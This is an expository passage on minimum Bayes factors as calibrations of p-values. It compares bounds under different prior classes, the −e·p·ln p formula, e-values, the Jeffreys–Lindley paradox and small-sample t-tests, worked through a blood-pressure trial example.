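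Held's paper on the nomogram makes a similar comparison, reproducing a calculation by the statistician R. Hooper. The priors are centred normals with a standard deviation of one or two times the smallest clinically important difference, and H0 has a prior probability of 90%. Held finds the posterior probability of H0 "quite close" to its minimum for power between about 40% and 95%. This slightly overstates the agreement for the wider prior. With that prior, a trial with 80% power to detect the smallest important difference and p = 0.05 gives a posterior probability of 89%, compared with a minimum of 81%. The corresponding Bayes factors, 0.88 and 0.47, differ nearly twofold, but the posterior probabilities are both high and close together because H0 starts at 90%.

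The bound can also be used to interpret confidence intervals. Pawel and colleagues test each possible null value in turn, centring the normal prior on the value under test. In the blood-pressure trial, the minimum Bayes factor is 1 for any effect within one standard error of the estimate (1.92 to 5.92 mmHg), so no normal prior centred on such a value makes the trial evidence against it. The 95% confidence interval, 0 to 7.84 mmHg, contains the values against which the evidence is at most 2.1 to 1. An interval that excludes only values against which the evidence could exceed 10 to 1 needs a confidence level of 99.43%, which gives −1.61 to 9.45 mmHg for this trial. A null value therefore needs a two-sided p-value of about 0.0057 before any centred normal prior gives a Bayes factor of 1/10. If the prior can be anything, a p-value of 0.032 is enough.

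### A prior with a free centre

An investigator with earlier trials of similar drugs might prefer a normal prior centred on a benefit, m standard errors from the null value. The z-value then has mean m and variance 1 + v under H1, and the same division gives

BF01 = √(1 + v) × exp(−½ [z² − (z − m)²/(1 + v)])

Suppose the prior has its centre at 6 mmHg and a standard deviation of 2 mmHg, so that m = 3 and v = 1. The trial's Bayes factor is then 0.27, or 1/3.7, which is smaller than any centred normal prior can give. The bound of 1/2.1 covers only centred normal priors, so it does not apply to a reader with good reason to expect a benefit. But if the reader expects too large a benefit, the Bayes factor can favour the null. With the centre at 10 mmHg and the same standard deviation, BF01 is 2.1.

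The centre matters much less when the prior is wide. Pawel and colleagues give an example from RECOVERY, a trial of the drug dexamethasone in hospital patients with Covid-19. The trial measured the drug's effect as a log hazard ratio, which is zero if the drug does not change the death rate and negative if it lowers it. They compare a normal prior centred on −0.22, an effect the trial's steering committee had regarded as clinically relevant, with one centred on the null value. Both priors have a standard deviation of 2, about 40 times the standard error of the estimate. The two analyses give nearly the same intervals because a shift of 0.22 is small relative to the priors' standard deviation.

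What is the smallest Bayes factor if the centre is free? For a fixed v, m appears only in the term (z − m)², which can only raise BF01. The best centre is therefore the estimate itself, m = z, and this leaves

BF01 = √(1 + v) × exp(−z²/2)

Now v appears only in the square root. Because the prior is already centred on the estimate, widening it spreads out the predictions without improving the fit, so the Bayes factor keeps falling as v shrinks. In the limit v = 0, the prior is a single point at the estimate and BF01 is exp(−z²/2). The class of all normal priors, with any centre and any width, therefore has the same minimum as the class of all priors. Requiring normality does not by itself raise the minimum, and the higher minimum in the centred case comes from fixing the centre.

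When the prior's centre is free, the bound becomes less extreme only if the prior has a minimum width. If v must be at least v0, the bound is √(1 + v0) × exp(−z²/2). With v0 = 3 the square root is 2, so the bound for the trial doubles from 0.146 to 0.293, or 1/3.4. The prior that reaches this bound has its centre at 3.92 mmHg and a standard deviation of 3.46 mmHg, which leaves a 13% probability that the drug raises blood pressure. The bound nearly equals the one for symmetric priors, but only because v0 happens to be 3. With v0 = 8 the bound would be three times 0.146.

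The bound therefore depends strongly on v0, which is measured relative to the standard error. A minimum prior standard deviation of 3.46 mmHg gives v0 = 3 in this trial, but v0 = 12 in a trial with four times as many patients, where the standard error is 1 mmHg. At the same z-value, the bound rises from 0.293 to 0.53. A minimum width also excludes priors concentrated close to the null value, so this kind of bound can exceed 1. At z = 1.96 it does so when v0 is above 45.6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 13.5 mmHg in the original trial. Under any normal prior wider than that, even one centred on the estimate, the trial is evidence for "no effect".

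An investigator who is sure of the direction of the effect but not its size can take a normal prior centred on zero and keep only the half on the side of benefit. Sellke uses these half-normal priors for one-sided tests. At z = 1.96, the minimum Bayes factor over these priors is 0.248, or about 1/4.0. This is a little over half the bound for the full normal, because the discarded half contributed very little to the average likelihood.

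### Mixtures, including Cauchy and t priors

Many statisticians prefer priors with heavier tails than the normal, so that very large effects are not practically impossible under H1. Jeffreys recommended a Cauchy distribution for this kind of test. The centred normal bound also holds for the common heavy-tailed families, so they do not need separate bounds.

One can draw an effect from a Cauchy prior centred on zero by first drawing a variance and then drawing the effect from a normal distribution with mean zero and that variance. The same method gives a t distribution with k degrees of freedom and scale s if the variance is ks²/X, where X is a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. The Cauchy is the case k = 1. The tails are heavy because the variance is occasionally very large.

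Since the marginal likelihood is linear in the prior, 1/BF01 under such a mixture is a weighted average of its values under the normal components. None of these values exceeds 2.11 at z = 1.96, so their average cannot. Berger and Sellke make this point for Cauchy and t priors, and Sellke for mixtures in general. The formula z × exp(−(z² − 1)/2) is therefore the minimum over all mixtures of centred normals of different widths, a much larger class than the normal priors used to derive it.

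The bound is not tight for the Cauchy family alone. In the blood-pressure trial, the Cauchy prior that most favours H1 has a scale of about 1.1 standard errors, found numerically, and gives a Bayes factor of only about 1/1.6. A Cauchy prior with enough mass near the estimate also has some mass on very large effects, which are inconsistent with the trial's data. The same argument applies to the bound with a free centre and a minimum width. A prior with two or three humps, each a normal distribution with v of at least 3, cannot give a Bayes factor below 0.293 for the trial.

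Some symmetric, single-peaked priors are not mixtures of centred normals. The uniform prior from −5.56 to 5.56 mmHg is one, because its Bayes factor of 0.409 is below 0.473, the minimum for such mixtures. More generally, every mixture of normals gives some probability to effects of any size, so a prior that rules out effects beyond some limit is outside the class. If an investigator thinks the drug cannot change blood pressure by more than 6 mmHg in either direction, and finds all effects up to that limit equally plausible, the trial's Bayes factor is 0.41.

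### The four classes compared

The next table gives the minimum Bayes factor for each class at four two-sided p-values. The number in brackets is the lowest posterior probability of H0, starting from even prior odds. The entries use unrounded z-values.

| p-value | z | All priors | Symmetric | Single-peaked | Centred normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.645 | 1/3.87 (20.5%) | 1/1.94 (34.0%) | 1/1.57 (38.9%) | 1/1.43 (41.2%) |
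| 0.05 | 1.960 | 1/6.83 (12.8%) | 1/3.41 (22.7%) | 1/2.44 (29.0%) | 1/2.11 (32.1%) |
| 0.01 | 2.576 | 1/27.6 (3.5%) | 1/13.8 (6.8%) | 1/8.14 (10.9%) | 1/6.50 (13.3%) |
| 0.001 | 3.291 | 1/224 (0.44%) | 1/112 (0.88%) | 1/55.4 (1.8%) | 1/41.4 (2.4%) |

Published values differ slightly from those in the table, mostly because of rounding. For example, Berger and Sellke give 0.390 for the single-peaked class at p = 0.10, and Sellke gives 2.45 and 8.17 where the table has 2.44 and 8.14.

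The centred normal bound is z√e times the bound over all priors. This ratio is 3.2 at p = 0.05 and 5.4 at p = 0.001. It grows with z because a centred prior must be wider to cover a more distant estimate, which puts more of its mass on values away from the estimate.

The gap between the last two columns is smaller. The centred normal bound is 16% above the single-peaked one at p = 0.05 and 34% above it at p = 0.001. The ratio of the two bounds keeps growing, and Sellke's limits imply that it approaches 2.07, but only for z-values far beyond those in the table. For p-values of 0.01 and below, the lowest posterior probability under a centred normal prior is roughly 2 × p × z². This gives 13.3% at p = 0.01, which agrees with the table, and 2.2% at p = 0.001, compared with 2.4% in the table.

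Under the symmetric prior most favourable to the alternative, the probability of H0 must start at 15% for a result with p = 0.05 to lower it to 5%. Berger and Delampady give a starting probability of 11% for single-peaked priors, and it is 10% for normal priors centred on the null value.

Berger and Sellke suggest that the normal formula might be the most attractive of the four bounds because it is simple. Berger and Delampady agree that centred normals work "quite well", but they worry that the class omits too many sensible priors, and they prefer the single-peaked class. The mixture argument addresses much of this worry, since it also covers the Cauchy and t priors that people actually use. The priors still excluded are mainly those with an outer limit or an unusually flat top, and including them only moves the bound at p = 0.05 from 1/2.1 to 1/2.4. The normal formula seems good enough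 for a quick check of a published result if the reader has no strong expectation about the direction of the effect.

When there is such an expectation, a centred prior may be the wrong comparison. In a 2017 talk, Held recommends local alternatives for exploratory analyses, which generate hypotheses, and a simple alternative for a confirmatory study with a prespecified effect. The example is a trial with p = 0.01 that was designed to have 80% power at the 0.05 level, which puts the planned effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. Ignoring the sign of the z-value, Held finds a Bayes factor of 1/13 for the planned effect, when the smallest possible for any effect is 1/14. The centred normal bound for the same p-value is 1/6.5, so it would understate the evidence for the planned effect by half.

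## Bounds computed from the p-value alone

Every bound so far starts from a z-value, which requires an estimate, its standard error and a normal distribution. Some results come with none of these. For example, a researcher who checks whether data fit a model may have a p-value but no alternative model, and so no effect size to put a prior on. The researcher can still compute a minimum Bayes factor by treating the p-value as the data.

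The Bayes factor is then the density of p under H0 divided by its density under H1. If H0 is true and the test statistic is continuous, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. Calculating the density under H1 requires an assumption.

### The formula −e·p·ln p

If H1 is true, small p-values should be more common than large ones, so the density of p should fall as p grows. A convenient family with this shape is

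f(p | ξ) = ξ × p^(ξ − 1), with 0 < ξ ≤ 1

At ξ = 1 the density is uniform, so p-values have the same distribution under H1 as under H0. With smaller values of ξ, more of the p-values under H1 fall near zero. The probability of a result significant at the 0.05 level is then 0.05^ξ, which is 22% for ξ = 0.5 and 55% for ξ = 0.2, so a low ξ corresponds to a powerful test.

To find the smallest Bayes factor, hold p fixed and look for the ξ that makes it most probable. The logarithm of the density is ln ξ + (ξ − 1) ln p. Its derivative, 1/ξ + ln p, is zero at ξ = −1/ln p. At that value p^ξ equals 1/e, so the density is 1/(−e × p × ln p), and

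minBF01 = −e × p × ln p for p < 1/e

For p above 1/e (about 0.368), the best ξ would exceed 1, which is outside the family, so the minimum Bayes factor is 1. Putting a prior on ξ cannot give a Bayes factor below the bound, by the averaging argument used earlier.

For the blood-pressure trial, with p = 0.05, the Bayes factor is smallest at ξ = 0.334, where it equals 0.407, or 1/2.46. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of H0 is therefore at least 28.9%. For p = 0.005, the minimum Bayes factor is 1/13.9.

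Vladimir Vovk published an equivalent formula in 1993, and *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) made it widely known. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) credits Vovk and Sellke et al. with finding the family of densities independently. The statistics package JASP calls the reciprocal the Vovk–Sellke bound. According to *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019), Berger and Delampady had raised the idea of converting p-values into Bayes factors in 1987 but called it "ridiculous".

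### The hazard-rate condition

The family has one parameter, and nobody has a strong reason to think real p-values follow it exactly. How much wider can the class be before the bound fails?

The class of alternatives that gives the bound of 1/2.46 at p = 0.05 cannot include every decreasing density. Suppose that p is uniform between 0 and 0.05 under H1. Its density at 0.05 is then 20, and the Bayes factor is 1/20, the same as the p-value. No decreasing density can give a smaller Bayes factor, because a decreasing density above 20 at 0.05 would have a total probability above 1. So if we assume only that small p-values are more common under H1, the minimum Bayes factor is p, and the difference between 1/20 and 1/2.46 comes from further assumptions.

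Sellke and colleagues state the extra assumption in terms of Y = −ln p, which is large when p is small. Under H0, Y has an exponential distribution with rate 1. The hazard rate of Y at a value y, written h(y), is the density of Y at y divided by the probability that Y exceeds y. The condition is that under H1 this rate never increases with y. The density of Y can then be written as

f1(y) = h(y) × exp(−∫ h(s) ds) ≤ h(y) × exp(−y × h(y))

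where the integral runs from 0 to y. The inequality holds because h was at least as high at every earlier point as it is at y. The right-hand side is largest when h(y) = 1/y, where it equals 1/(e × y). Under H0 the density of Y is e^(−y), so the Bayes factor is at least e × y × e^(−y). Putting −ln p back in place of y gives −e × p × ln p again, now for a much larger class.

The condition is easier to judge in terms of p-values. Among tests of real effects, some share of those that reach p < 0.05 also reach p < 0.025. The condition implies that the share of those reaching p < 0.001 that also reach p < 0.0005 is at least as large. Under H0, both shares are one half.

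Centred normal priors meet the condition. For a two-sided z-test and a prior standard deviation of 2.73 standard errors, the two shares are 88% and 90%. Sellke and colleagues had only plotted curves that appeared to decrease as required. In a later technical report, Sellke derived the result from a known property of the normal distribution's tail.

A single fixed effect does not meet the condition. If every real effect is exactly two standard errors, the shares are 78% and 70%, because z-values far above 2 become rare under H1 too. This is why the symmetric two-point prior could reach a Bayes factor of 1/3.4 at p = 0.05, and why a planned effect of 2.8 standard errors gave 1/13 at p = 0.01, where −e·p·ln p is 1/8. Sellke and colleagues consider the class of all symmetric priors much too large. That seems fair for exploratory work, but an investigator who had a specific effect in mind before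 the trial can justifiably use the smaller Bayes factor.

The numerator can also be wrong. With discrete data, such as counts of patients who recover, small p-values can be rarer under H0 than their nominal values imply. *From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Hypothesis* (Vélez, Pérez and Pericchi, 2022) models this by giving p the density ξ0 × p^(ξ0 − 1) under H0, with ξ0 above 1. The bound becomes −e × ξ0 × p^ξ0 × ln p. With ξ0 = 1.1, it falls from 1/2.5 to 1/3.0 at p = 0.05.

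### How well the bound holds in standard tests

Sellke "will forgive the reader" who does not find the derivation completely convincing, so most of the report compares the formula with Bayes factors from ordinary priors on effect sizes.

In two-sided z-tests, the bound holds for every centred normal prior, and so for mixtures of them such as the Cauchy. It is rather loose for these priors. At p = 0.05, the smallest Bayes factor they can give is 1/2.1. As z grows, the strongest evidence they can give tends to 66% of what the formula allows.

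Some single-peaked priors give slightly more evidence against the hypothesis than the bound −e·p·ln p allows. At p = 0.05 the formula and the single-peaked minimum are almost identical (0.407 and 0.409). At p = 0.001 the best uniform prior gives 1/55, compared with 1/53 from the formula. At z = 5 it gives 8% more evidence than the formula allows, and this excess tends to 36% as p approaches 0. The formula is therefore a good substitute for the single-peaked bound at any p-value a reader is likely to meet, and it avoids the numerical search for the half-width K.

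Sellke also gives a rule for estimating the Bayes factor itself. For p-values from 0.05 to 0.001, the evidence against H0 is about three quarters of the maximum if the median p-value under H1 is between 0.05 and 0.01. The rule gives 1.8, 6.0 and 40 to 1 at p = 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. These are close to the values given earlier for a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.73 standard errors. The uniform prior from −4.85 to 4.85 standard errors, which Efron and Gous matched to Fisher's verbal scale for p-values, gives between 0.7 and 1.1 times the maximum.

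The bound can fail for t-tests with few degrees of freedom, where investigators estimate the standard deviation from a handful of observations. With 3 degrees of freedom and p = 0.001, a centred normal prior on the standardised effect can give evidence more than 2.5 times as strong as the bound. With 10 degrees of freedom, the excess is at most about 25% for p-values between 0.05 and 0.001. Sellke calculates that the bound holds from 10 degrees of freedom upwards at p = 0.05 and from 19 upwards at p = 0.001.

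The bound could also fail if researchers screen effects, running a formal experiment only when preliminary data suggest an effect of about two standard errors and then publishing the formal result without the preliminary data. The real effects that reach a formal test would cluster one or two standard errors from zero instead of spreading around it. In Sellke's illustration, every real effect is between 1.5 and 2 standard errors and the test is one-sided. A z-value of 1.75 has p = 0.04, for which the formula allows at most 2.86 to 1 against H0, but the likelihood ratio is at least exp((1.75² − 0.25²)/2), or 4.48 to 1.

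Sellke replies that if the Bayes factor against H0 for p = 0.05 could plausibly be anything from 2 to 7, a researcher who puts the burden of proof on the alternative should use 2, unless there is a specific reason to expect more. This is a sensible default for a reader who doesn't know how the researchers chose the hypothesis, but it is less convincing if the reader knows that a promising pilot study came first.

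Optional stopping is less of a problem for these bounds. If an experimenter keeps collecting data until p drops below 0.05, the p-value is no longer uniform under H0. But a stopping rule that depends only on the data does not change the Bayes factor. For a z-test with a centred normal prior, the bound holds at every sample size, so it also holds for the final p-value.

### The rival formula −e·q·ln q

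Leonhard Held and Manuela Ott proposed a second formula, based on a different family of decreasing densities:

f(p | ξ) = ξ × (1 − p)^(ξ − 1), with ξ ≥ 1

With q = 1 − p, this is the earlier density with q in place of p, and the same calculus gives

minBF01 = −e × q × ln q for p < 1 − 1/e

At p = 0.05 the second bound is 0.132, or about 1/7.5, which is about a third of the first bound. For small p it is close to e × p. The table compares the two formulas with the minimum Bayes factor over all priors in a z-test, exp(−z²/2).

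| p-value | −e·p·ln p | −e·q·ln q | All priors, z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1/1.60 | 1/3.88 | 1/3.87 |
| 0.05 | 1/2.46 | 1/7.55 | 1/6.83 |
| 0.01 | 1/7.99 | 1/37.0 | 1/27.6 |
| 0.005 | 1/13.9 | 1/73.8 | 1/51.4 |
| 0.001 | 1/53.3 | 1/368 | 1/224 |

The families differ most near p = 0. In the first, the density rises without limit as p shrinks, so a tiny p-value is very strong evidence for H1. In the second, the density levels off at ξ. With ξ = 20, a p-value of 0.001 gives 19.6 to 1 against H0, and one of one in a million gives 20 to 1. In *When is a harmonic mean p-value a Bayes factor?*, Wilson (2019) has reservations about the second family because its Bayes factors vary slowly near zero.

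R Documentation's *Calibrations of two-sided p-values directly based on the p-value*, the manual page for Held and Ott's software, labels the first formula "exploratory" and the second "confirmatory". It distinguishes them by "prior sample size", the sum of the beta distribution's two parameters, which is at most 2 in the first family and at least 2 in the second. The labels match Held's earlier advice on which alternatives suit each kind of study.

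The manual page also warns that the second formula may suit small samples but is "too conservative" for larger ones. This is because, as the last column of the table shows, no prior can give a Bayes factor as small as −e·q·ln q in a z-test at these p-values, so the formula gives a valid but needlessly weak bound. For a large confirmatory trial, it seems better to calculate the Bayes factor for the planned effect directly. In the earlier example with p = 0.01, that Bayes factor was 1/13, whereas the "confirmatory" formula gives a lower bound of 1/37.

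### Sorting many tests by p-value

The bound also has an interpretation that doesn't require prior probabilities. Sellke imagines a large collection of tests, sorted into narrow bins by p-value, in which the ratio of false nulls to true nulls is r. True nulls spread evenly over the bins, while false nulls follow the density f(p). The ratio of false to true nulls in a bin around p is therefore about r × f(p). If the bound holds, f(p) is at most 1/(−e·p·ln p), so among tests with p close to 0.01, the ratio is at most 8 times r.

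Sellke cites an estimate by Sterne and Smith that r = 1/9, or nine true nulls in every ten tested, is consistent with the epidemiological literature. The bound then implies that at least 79% of the nulls are true among results with p near 0.05, at least 53% near 0.01 and at least 14% near 0.001.

Berger and Sellke's astronomer sorted tests in the same way, with r = 1, and found that at least 22% of the nulls were true among tests with z between 1.96 and 2. With −e·p·ln p, the minimum is 29%, because the hazard-rate condition excludes the case in which all the real effects are about two standard errors.

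Sellke and colleagues adapt the astronomer example into a classroom simulation, in which half of a long series of experimental drugs have a negligible effect. Among drugs with p near 0.05, at least 23% are ineffective, and typically close to 50% are. For p near 0.01, the minimum is 7% and the typical share is about 15%. Both minimums match those already found for symmetric priors. A p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 occurs in 1% of tests when the drug does nothing and in at most 3.7% when it works. If the effect is four standard errors, a p-value in this range is rarer than under H0, because most such trials give much smaller p-values.

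The bins have to be narrow. Among all tests with p below 0.05, the lower limit on the share of true nulls is only 4.8%. This grouping is equivalent to the earlier vague report that z was at least 1.96. Sellke and colleagues call it "an egregious mistake" to report p = 0.049 as p < 0.05 and then reason from p < 0.05.

They also derive the 28.9% as an error rate, without any prior probabilities. For the alternative with ξ = 1/2 and an observed p of 0.05, the p-value for the reverse test, of H1 against H0, is 1 − √0.05 = 0.776. They pair this result with p = 0.776, which has the same strength by this measure but would lead to accepting H0. For a narrow band of strengths around 0.776, the corresponding band of p-values near 0.05 is 0.447 times as wide as the one near 0.776, and so 0.447 times as probable under H0. Given that one of the two results occurred, the probability of wrongly rejecting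 H0 is therefore 0.447/1.447, or 30.9%. The smallest such error rate over all values of ξ is 28.9%, the same as the lowest posterior probability of H0 with even prior odds.

Sellke and colleagues concede that frequentists normally want an upper limit on an error rate, while their formula gives a lower limit. They recommend a full Bayesian or conditional frequentist analysis whenever the alternative is specified, and "definitely" recommend the formula only for checking the fit of a model with no alternative in mind.

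### Why the reciprocal is not an e-value

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against H0 whose expected value under H0 is at most 1. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against H0, at odds that give no expected profit if H0 is true. A payout of 20 is good evidence against H0, since the probability under H0 of a payout that large or larger is at most 1/20. Any Bayes factor against a point null, 1/BF01, is an e-value if the analyst fixes g in advance, because its expected value under H0 is the integral of the marginal density under H1, which is 1.

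Is the reciprocal of the bound, 2.46 at p = 0.05, also an e-value? Vovk and Wang call a function that turns every valid p-value into an e-value a calibrator, and show that a decreasing function of p is a calibrator exactly when its integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. For any fixed ξ, the density ξ × p^(ξ − 1) integrates to 1 and passes. For the reciprocal of the bound, the part of the integral below 1/e is

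∫ dp / (e × p × ln(1/p)) = (1/e) × ∫ du/u

where u = ln(1/p) runs from 1 to infinity. This integral is infinite, and so is the expected payout under H0. The bettor has chosen ξ after seeing p. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* makes the rule explicit for a series of tests: that 2026 paper lets the analyst choose a new calibrator for each p-value, but only on the basis of earlier data.

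There are two simple ways to get a real e-value. One is to fix ξ at, say, 1/2, which gives 1/(2√p). The other is to average over all ξ between 0 and 1 with equal weight, which Vovk and Wang show gives (1 − p + p ln p)/(p (ln p)²).

| p-value | Maximum over ξ (not an e-value) | ξ = 1/2 | Average over ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.46 | 2.24 | 1.78 |
| 0.01 | 7.99 | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| 0.001 | 53.3 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
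| 0.000001 | 26,600 | 500 | 5,240 |

At p = 0.05, fixing ξ at 1/2 only slightly reduces the evidence against the hypothesis, because 1/2 is not far from the best value of 0.334. The reduction grows as p shrinks and the best ξ moves towards zero.

For a single test, the infinite expectation is less of a problem than it may seem, because it comes from extremely small p-values. The integral grows very slowly, and p-values above one in a million contribute only 1.6 to it. Vélez and colleagues prove that −e·p·ln p is itself a valid p-value, so under H0 its reciprocal reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, and the actual probability is 0.0032.

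The bound can mislead when it is used to combine studies. The product of independent e-values is an e-value, but the reciprocal of the bound is never below 1, so multiplying it across studies can never reduce the evidence against H0. If a drug has no effect, the natural logarithm of the reciprocal averages 0.149 per study, and after 20 studies the product has a geometric mean of about 20 to 1 against the true null. With ξ fixed at 1/2, the geometric mean after 20 studies is about 1/48, which correctly favours H0.

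The maximum is still useful as an upper bound. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) uses it to calculate how small a p-value must be for some choice of ξ to give the e-value a procedure needs. For an e-value of 20, for instance, p must be below 0.0032, or below 0.0006 if ξ is fixed at 1/2.

The same check on the bound over all priors gives a worse result. Its reciprocal is exp(z²/2), and under H0 the expected value is

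∫ exp(z²/2) × φ(z) dz = ∫ 1/√(2π) dz

The integrand is constant, so the integral over all z is infinite, and z-values between −1.96 and 1.96 alone contribute 1.56. For an effect of d standard errors fixed in advance, the likelihood ratio exp(dz − d²/2) has an expected value of exactly 1. If the blood-pressure investigators had named 3.92 mmHg as their alternative before the trial, their ratio of 6.8 to 1 against "no effect" would have been an e-value. Because they took 3.92 mmHg from the data, the ratio is only an upper limit on the e-values they could have obtained by naming an effect in advance.

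## How sample size and the number of parameters change the bound

The main formulas for the minimum Bayes factor do not contain the sample size. If a trial with 20 patients and a trial with 20,000 both give z = 1.96, the centred normal bound is 1/2.1 for both. But under a prior fixed in advance, the same z-value can be evidence against H0 in the small trial and evidence for H0 in the large one.

### Fixed priors and the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

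To see this, treat the blood-pressure trial as n independent measurements of the drug's effect, each with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. The standard error is then 20/√n, so the trial's 2 mmHg corresponds to n = 100. Let the prior also be normal, with its centre at zero and a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. Statisticians call this a unit-information prior, because it carries as much information as one measurement. The relative prior variance v then equals n, and the usual formula becomes

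BF01 = √(1 + n) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(1 + n))

Berger and Sellke use this prior as a stand-in for Jeffreys's Cauchy. Starting from even prior odds, they find these posterior probabilities of H0:

| p-value | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35% | 33% | 37% | 42% | 52% | 60% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 21% | 13% | 14% | 16% | 22% | 27% | 53% |
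| 0.001 | 8.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 12.4% |

In every row, the probability of H0 dips slightly and then rises, approaching 1 as n grows, however small the p-value. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

The estimates help explain this. With 20 measurements, z = 1.96 means an estimated reduction of 8.8 mmHg. With 20,000, it means a reduction of 0.28 mmHg. If the drug really lowered pressure by 4 mmHg, the larger trial would typically give a z-value of about 28, so 1.96 is a very odd result under most of the effects that are plausible under the prior. It is only slightly odd under H0, so the Bayes factor is about 21 in favour of H0. In the trial with 20 measurements, the same Bayes factor is 1/1.4, which is slightly against H0.

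For p-values below 0.10, *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* simplifies the unit-information result to a rule of thumb, BF01 ≈ 3p√n. With n = 100, the rule gives 1.5 at p = 0.05, the same as the exact formula, and 1/6.7 at p = 0.005, where the exact value is 1/4.9. Jeffreys thought an error of up to a factor of 3 would seldom matter. The paper also tests a more general version of the approximation, with a Cauchy prior, on 704 published t-tests, and the approximation's error exceeds a factor of 3 only in very small samples. The conventional verbal labels for p-values match similar labels for Bayes factors only when n is about 8. In larger samples, the p-value labels overstate the evidence.

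The minimum Bayes factor avoids the paradox because its prior changes with n. The best centred normal prior has v = z² − 1, so its standard deviation is always 1.69 standard errors at z = 1.96. That is 7.5 mmHg with 20 measurements and 0.24 mmHg with 20,000. The prior narrows at the same rate as the estimate shrinks, so the penalty on H1 for predicting large effects that did not occur does not grow with n. The prior need not be one that anyone could believe. The unit-information prior coincides with the best one when n = z² − 1, which is about 3 at p = 0.05 and about 10 at p = 0.001. The values in each row of the table are lowest near these sample sizes.

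The bound still cannot measure evidence for H0. A result with z = 1 and n = 100 gives a Bayes factor of 6.1 in favour of H0 under the unit-information prior, but its centred normal bound is 1. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *From p-values to Bayes Factors with 3p√n* suggests reporting both numbers as a band if readers question the unit-information prior. For the blood-pressure trial, the band runs from 1.5 in favour of H0 to 2.1 against it. This seems more informative than either number alone because it shows that the trial cannot be strong evidence against "no effect" and may not be evidence against it at all.

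### Small samples and t-tests

The formulas in z assume a known standard error. In a small study, investigators have to estimate it and usually use a t-test. Under H0, the t-statistic from k + 1 observations has a t distribution with k degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal.

Sellke puts a centred normal prior with standard deviation τ on the standardised effect, meaning the true effect divided by the standard deviation of a single observation. Under H1 the t-statistic then has the same t distribution as under H0, but stretched by a factor √w, where w = 1 + (k + 1)τ². Dividing the two densities gives

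BF01 = √w × [(1 + t²/(kw)) / (1 + t²/k)]^((k+1)/2)

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives w = t², the same condition as for the z-test. The strongest possible evidence against H0, for t above 1, is therefore

1/minBF01 = [(k + t²)/(k + 1)]^((k+1)/2) / t

Take a study of ten patients with p = 0.05. There are 9 degrees of freedom and t = 2.262, so the fraction in brackets is (9 + 5.117)/10 = 1.412. Its fifth power is 5.61, and dividing by 2.262 gives 2.48. The minimum Bayes factor is 1/2.48, compared with 1/2.11 for a z-test with the same p-value. The formula gives these bounds for other sample sizes:

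| Observations | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3.38 | 1/14.7 | 1/140 |
| 10 | 1/2.48 | 1/8.81 | 1/68.6 |
| 20 | 1/2.28 | 1/7.52 | 1/53.2 |
| 100 | 1/2.14 | 1/6.68 | 1/43.5 |
| no limit (z-test) | 1/2.11 | 1/6.50 | 1/41.4 |

So the maximum evidence against the null hypothesis at a given p-value is larger in smaller samples. Held and Ott showed this for linear regression in 2016, using g-priors, which are normal priors centred on zero whose covariance matrix is g times that of the estimated coefficients. Here g has the same role as v. Minimizing the Bayes factor over g gives a bound that depends on the sample size and approaches the z-test bound as the sample grows.

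The reason is that the p-value includes the probability of results more extreme than the one observed, while the Bayes factor does not. For a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and p = 0.05, 16% of the p-value comes from results more than twice as far from zero as the one observed, compared with 0.2% for a normal distribution. When more of the 5% lies far out in the tail, the observed result has a lower density under H0. The effect is large with four observations but hardly matters with a hundred.

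The comparison applies only to studies with the same p-value, so it doesn't imply that a small study of a drug is better evidence than a large one. If the drug has a real effect, the large study will usually have a much smaller p-value.

Sellke admits that the prior has a "very unrealistic feature". It makes the expected size of the drug's effect proportional to the variability between patients, so if doctors learned that blood pressure varied twice as much as they had thought, they would have to expect effects twice as large. If the prior for the effect does not depend on that variability, the standardised effect follows a mixture of normal distributions centred at zero. The bound still holds by the averaging argument, but it is usually looser than necessary.

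Ott and Held later used logistic regression to extend the method to 2×2 tables, such as recovered or not by drug or placebo. At every p-value they considered, the maximal evidence against H0 was again larger in smaller samples, including when they allowed all symmetric priors. Fisher's exact test, the usual small-sample test for these tables, tends to give p-values that are too large. As the sample size grew, the minimum Bayes factors for its p-values did not on average approach the large-sample bound, although those for less conservative versions of the test did. Putting a p-value from Fisher's test into a large-sample formula may therefore understate the evidence the table could provide.

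### Several parameters at once

Suppose the investigators test whether the drug has no effect in any of ten age groups. Under H0, all d = 10 parameters are now zero. If the estimates are independent, the standard test statistic T is the sum of the ten squared z-values, and under H0 it has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.

Give each effect an independent normal prior, centred on zero, with relative variance v. Multiplying the d one-parameter Bayes factors gives

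BF01 = (1 + v)^(d/2) × exp(−(T/2) × v/(1 + v))

The one-parameter argument goes through with T in place of z² and d/2 in place of 1/2. The best variance is 1 + v = T/d, the average squared z-value, and

minBF01 = (T/d)^(d/2) × exp(−(T − d)/2) for T > d

If T is d or less, the bound is 1. The table gives this bound and the minimum over all priors, exp(−T/2), at p = 0.05.

| Parameters | T at p = 0.05 | Centred normal | All priors |
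|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 1/2.11 | 1/6.83 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 1/2.46 | 1/20 |
| 5 | 11.07 | 1/2.85 | 1/253 |
| 10 | 18.31 | 1/3.10 | 1/9,450 |
| 20 | 31.41 | 1/3.29 | 1/6.6 million |

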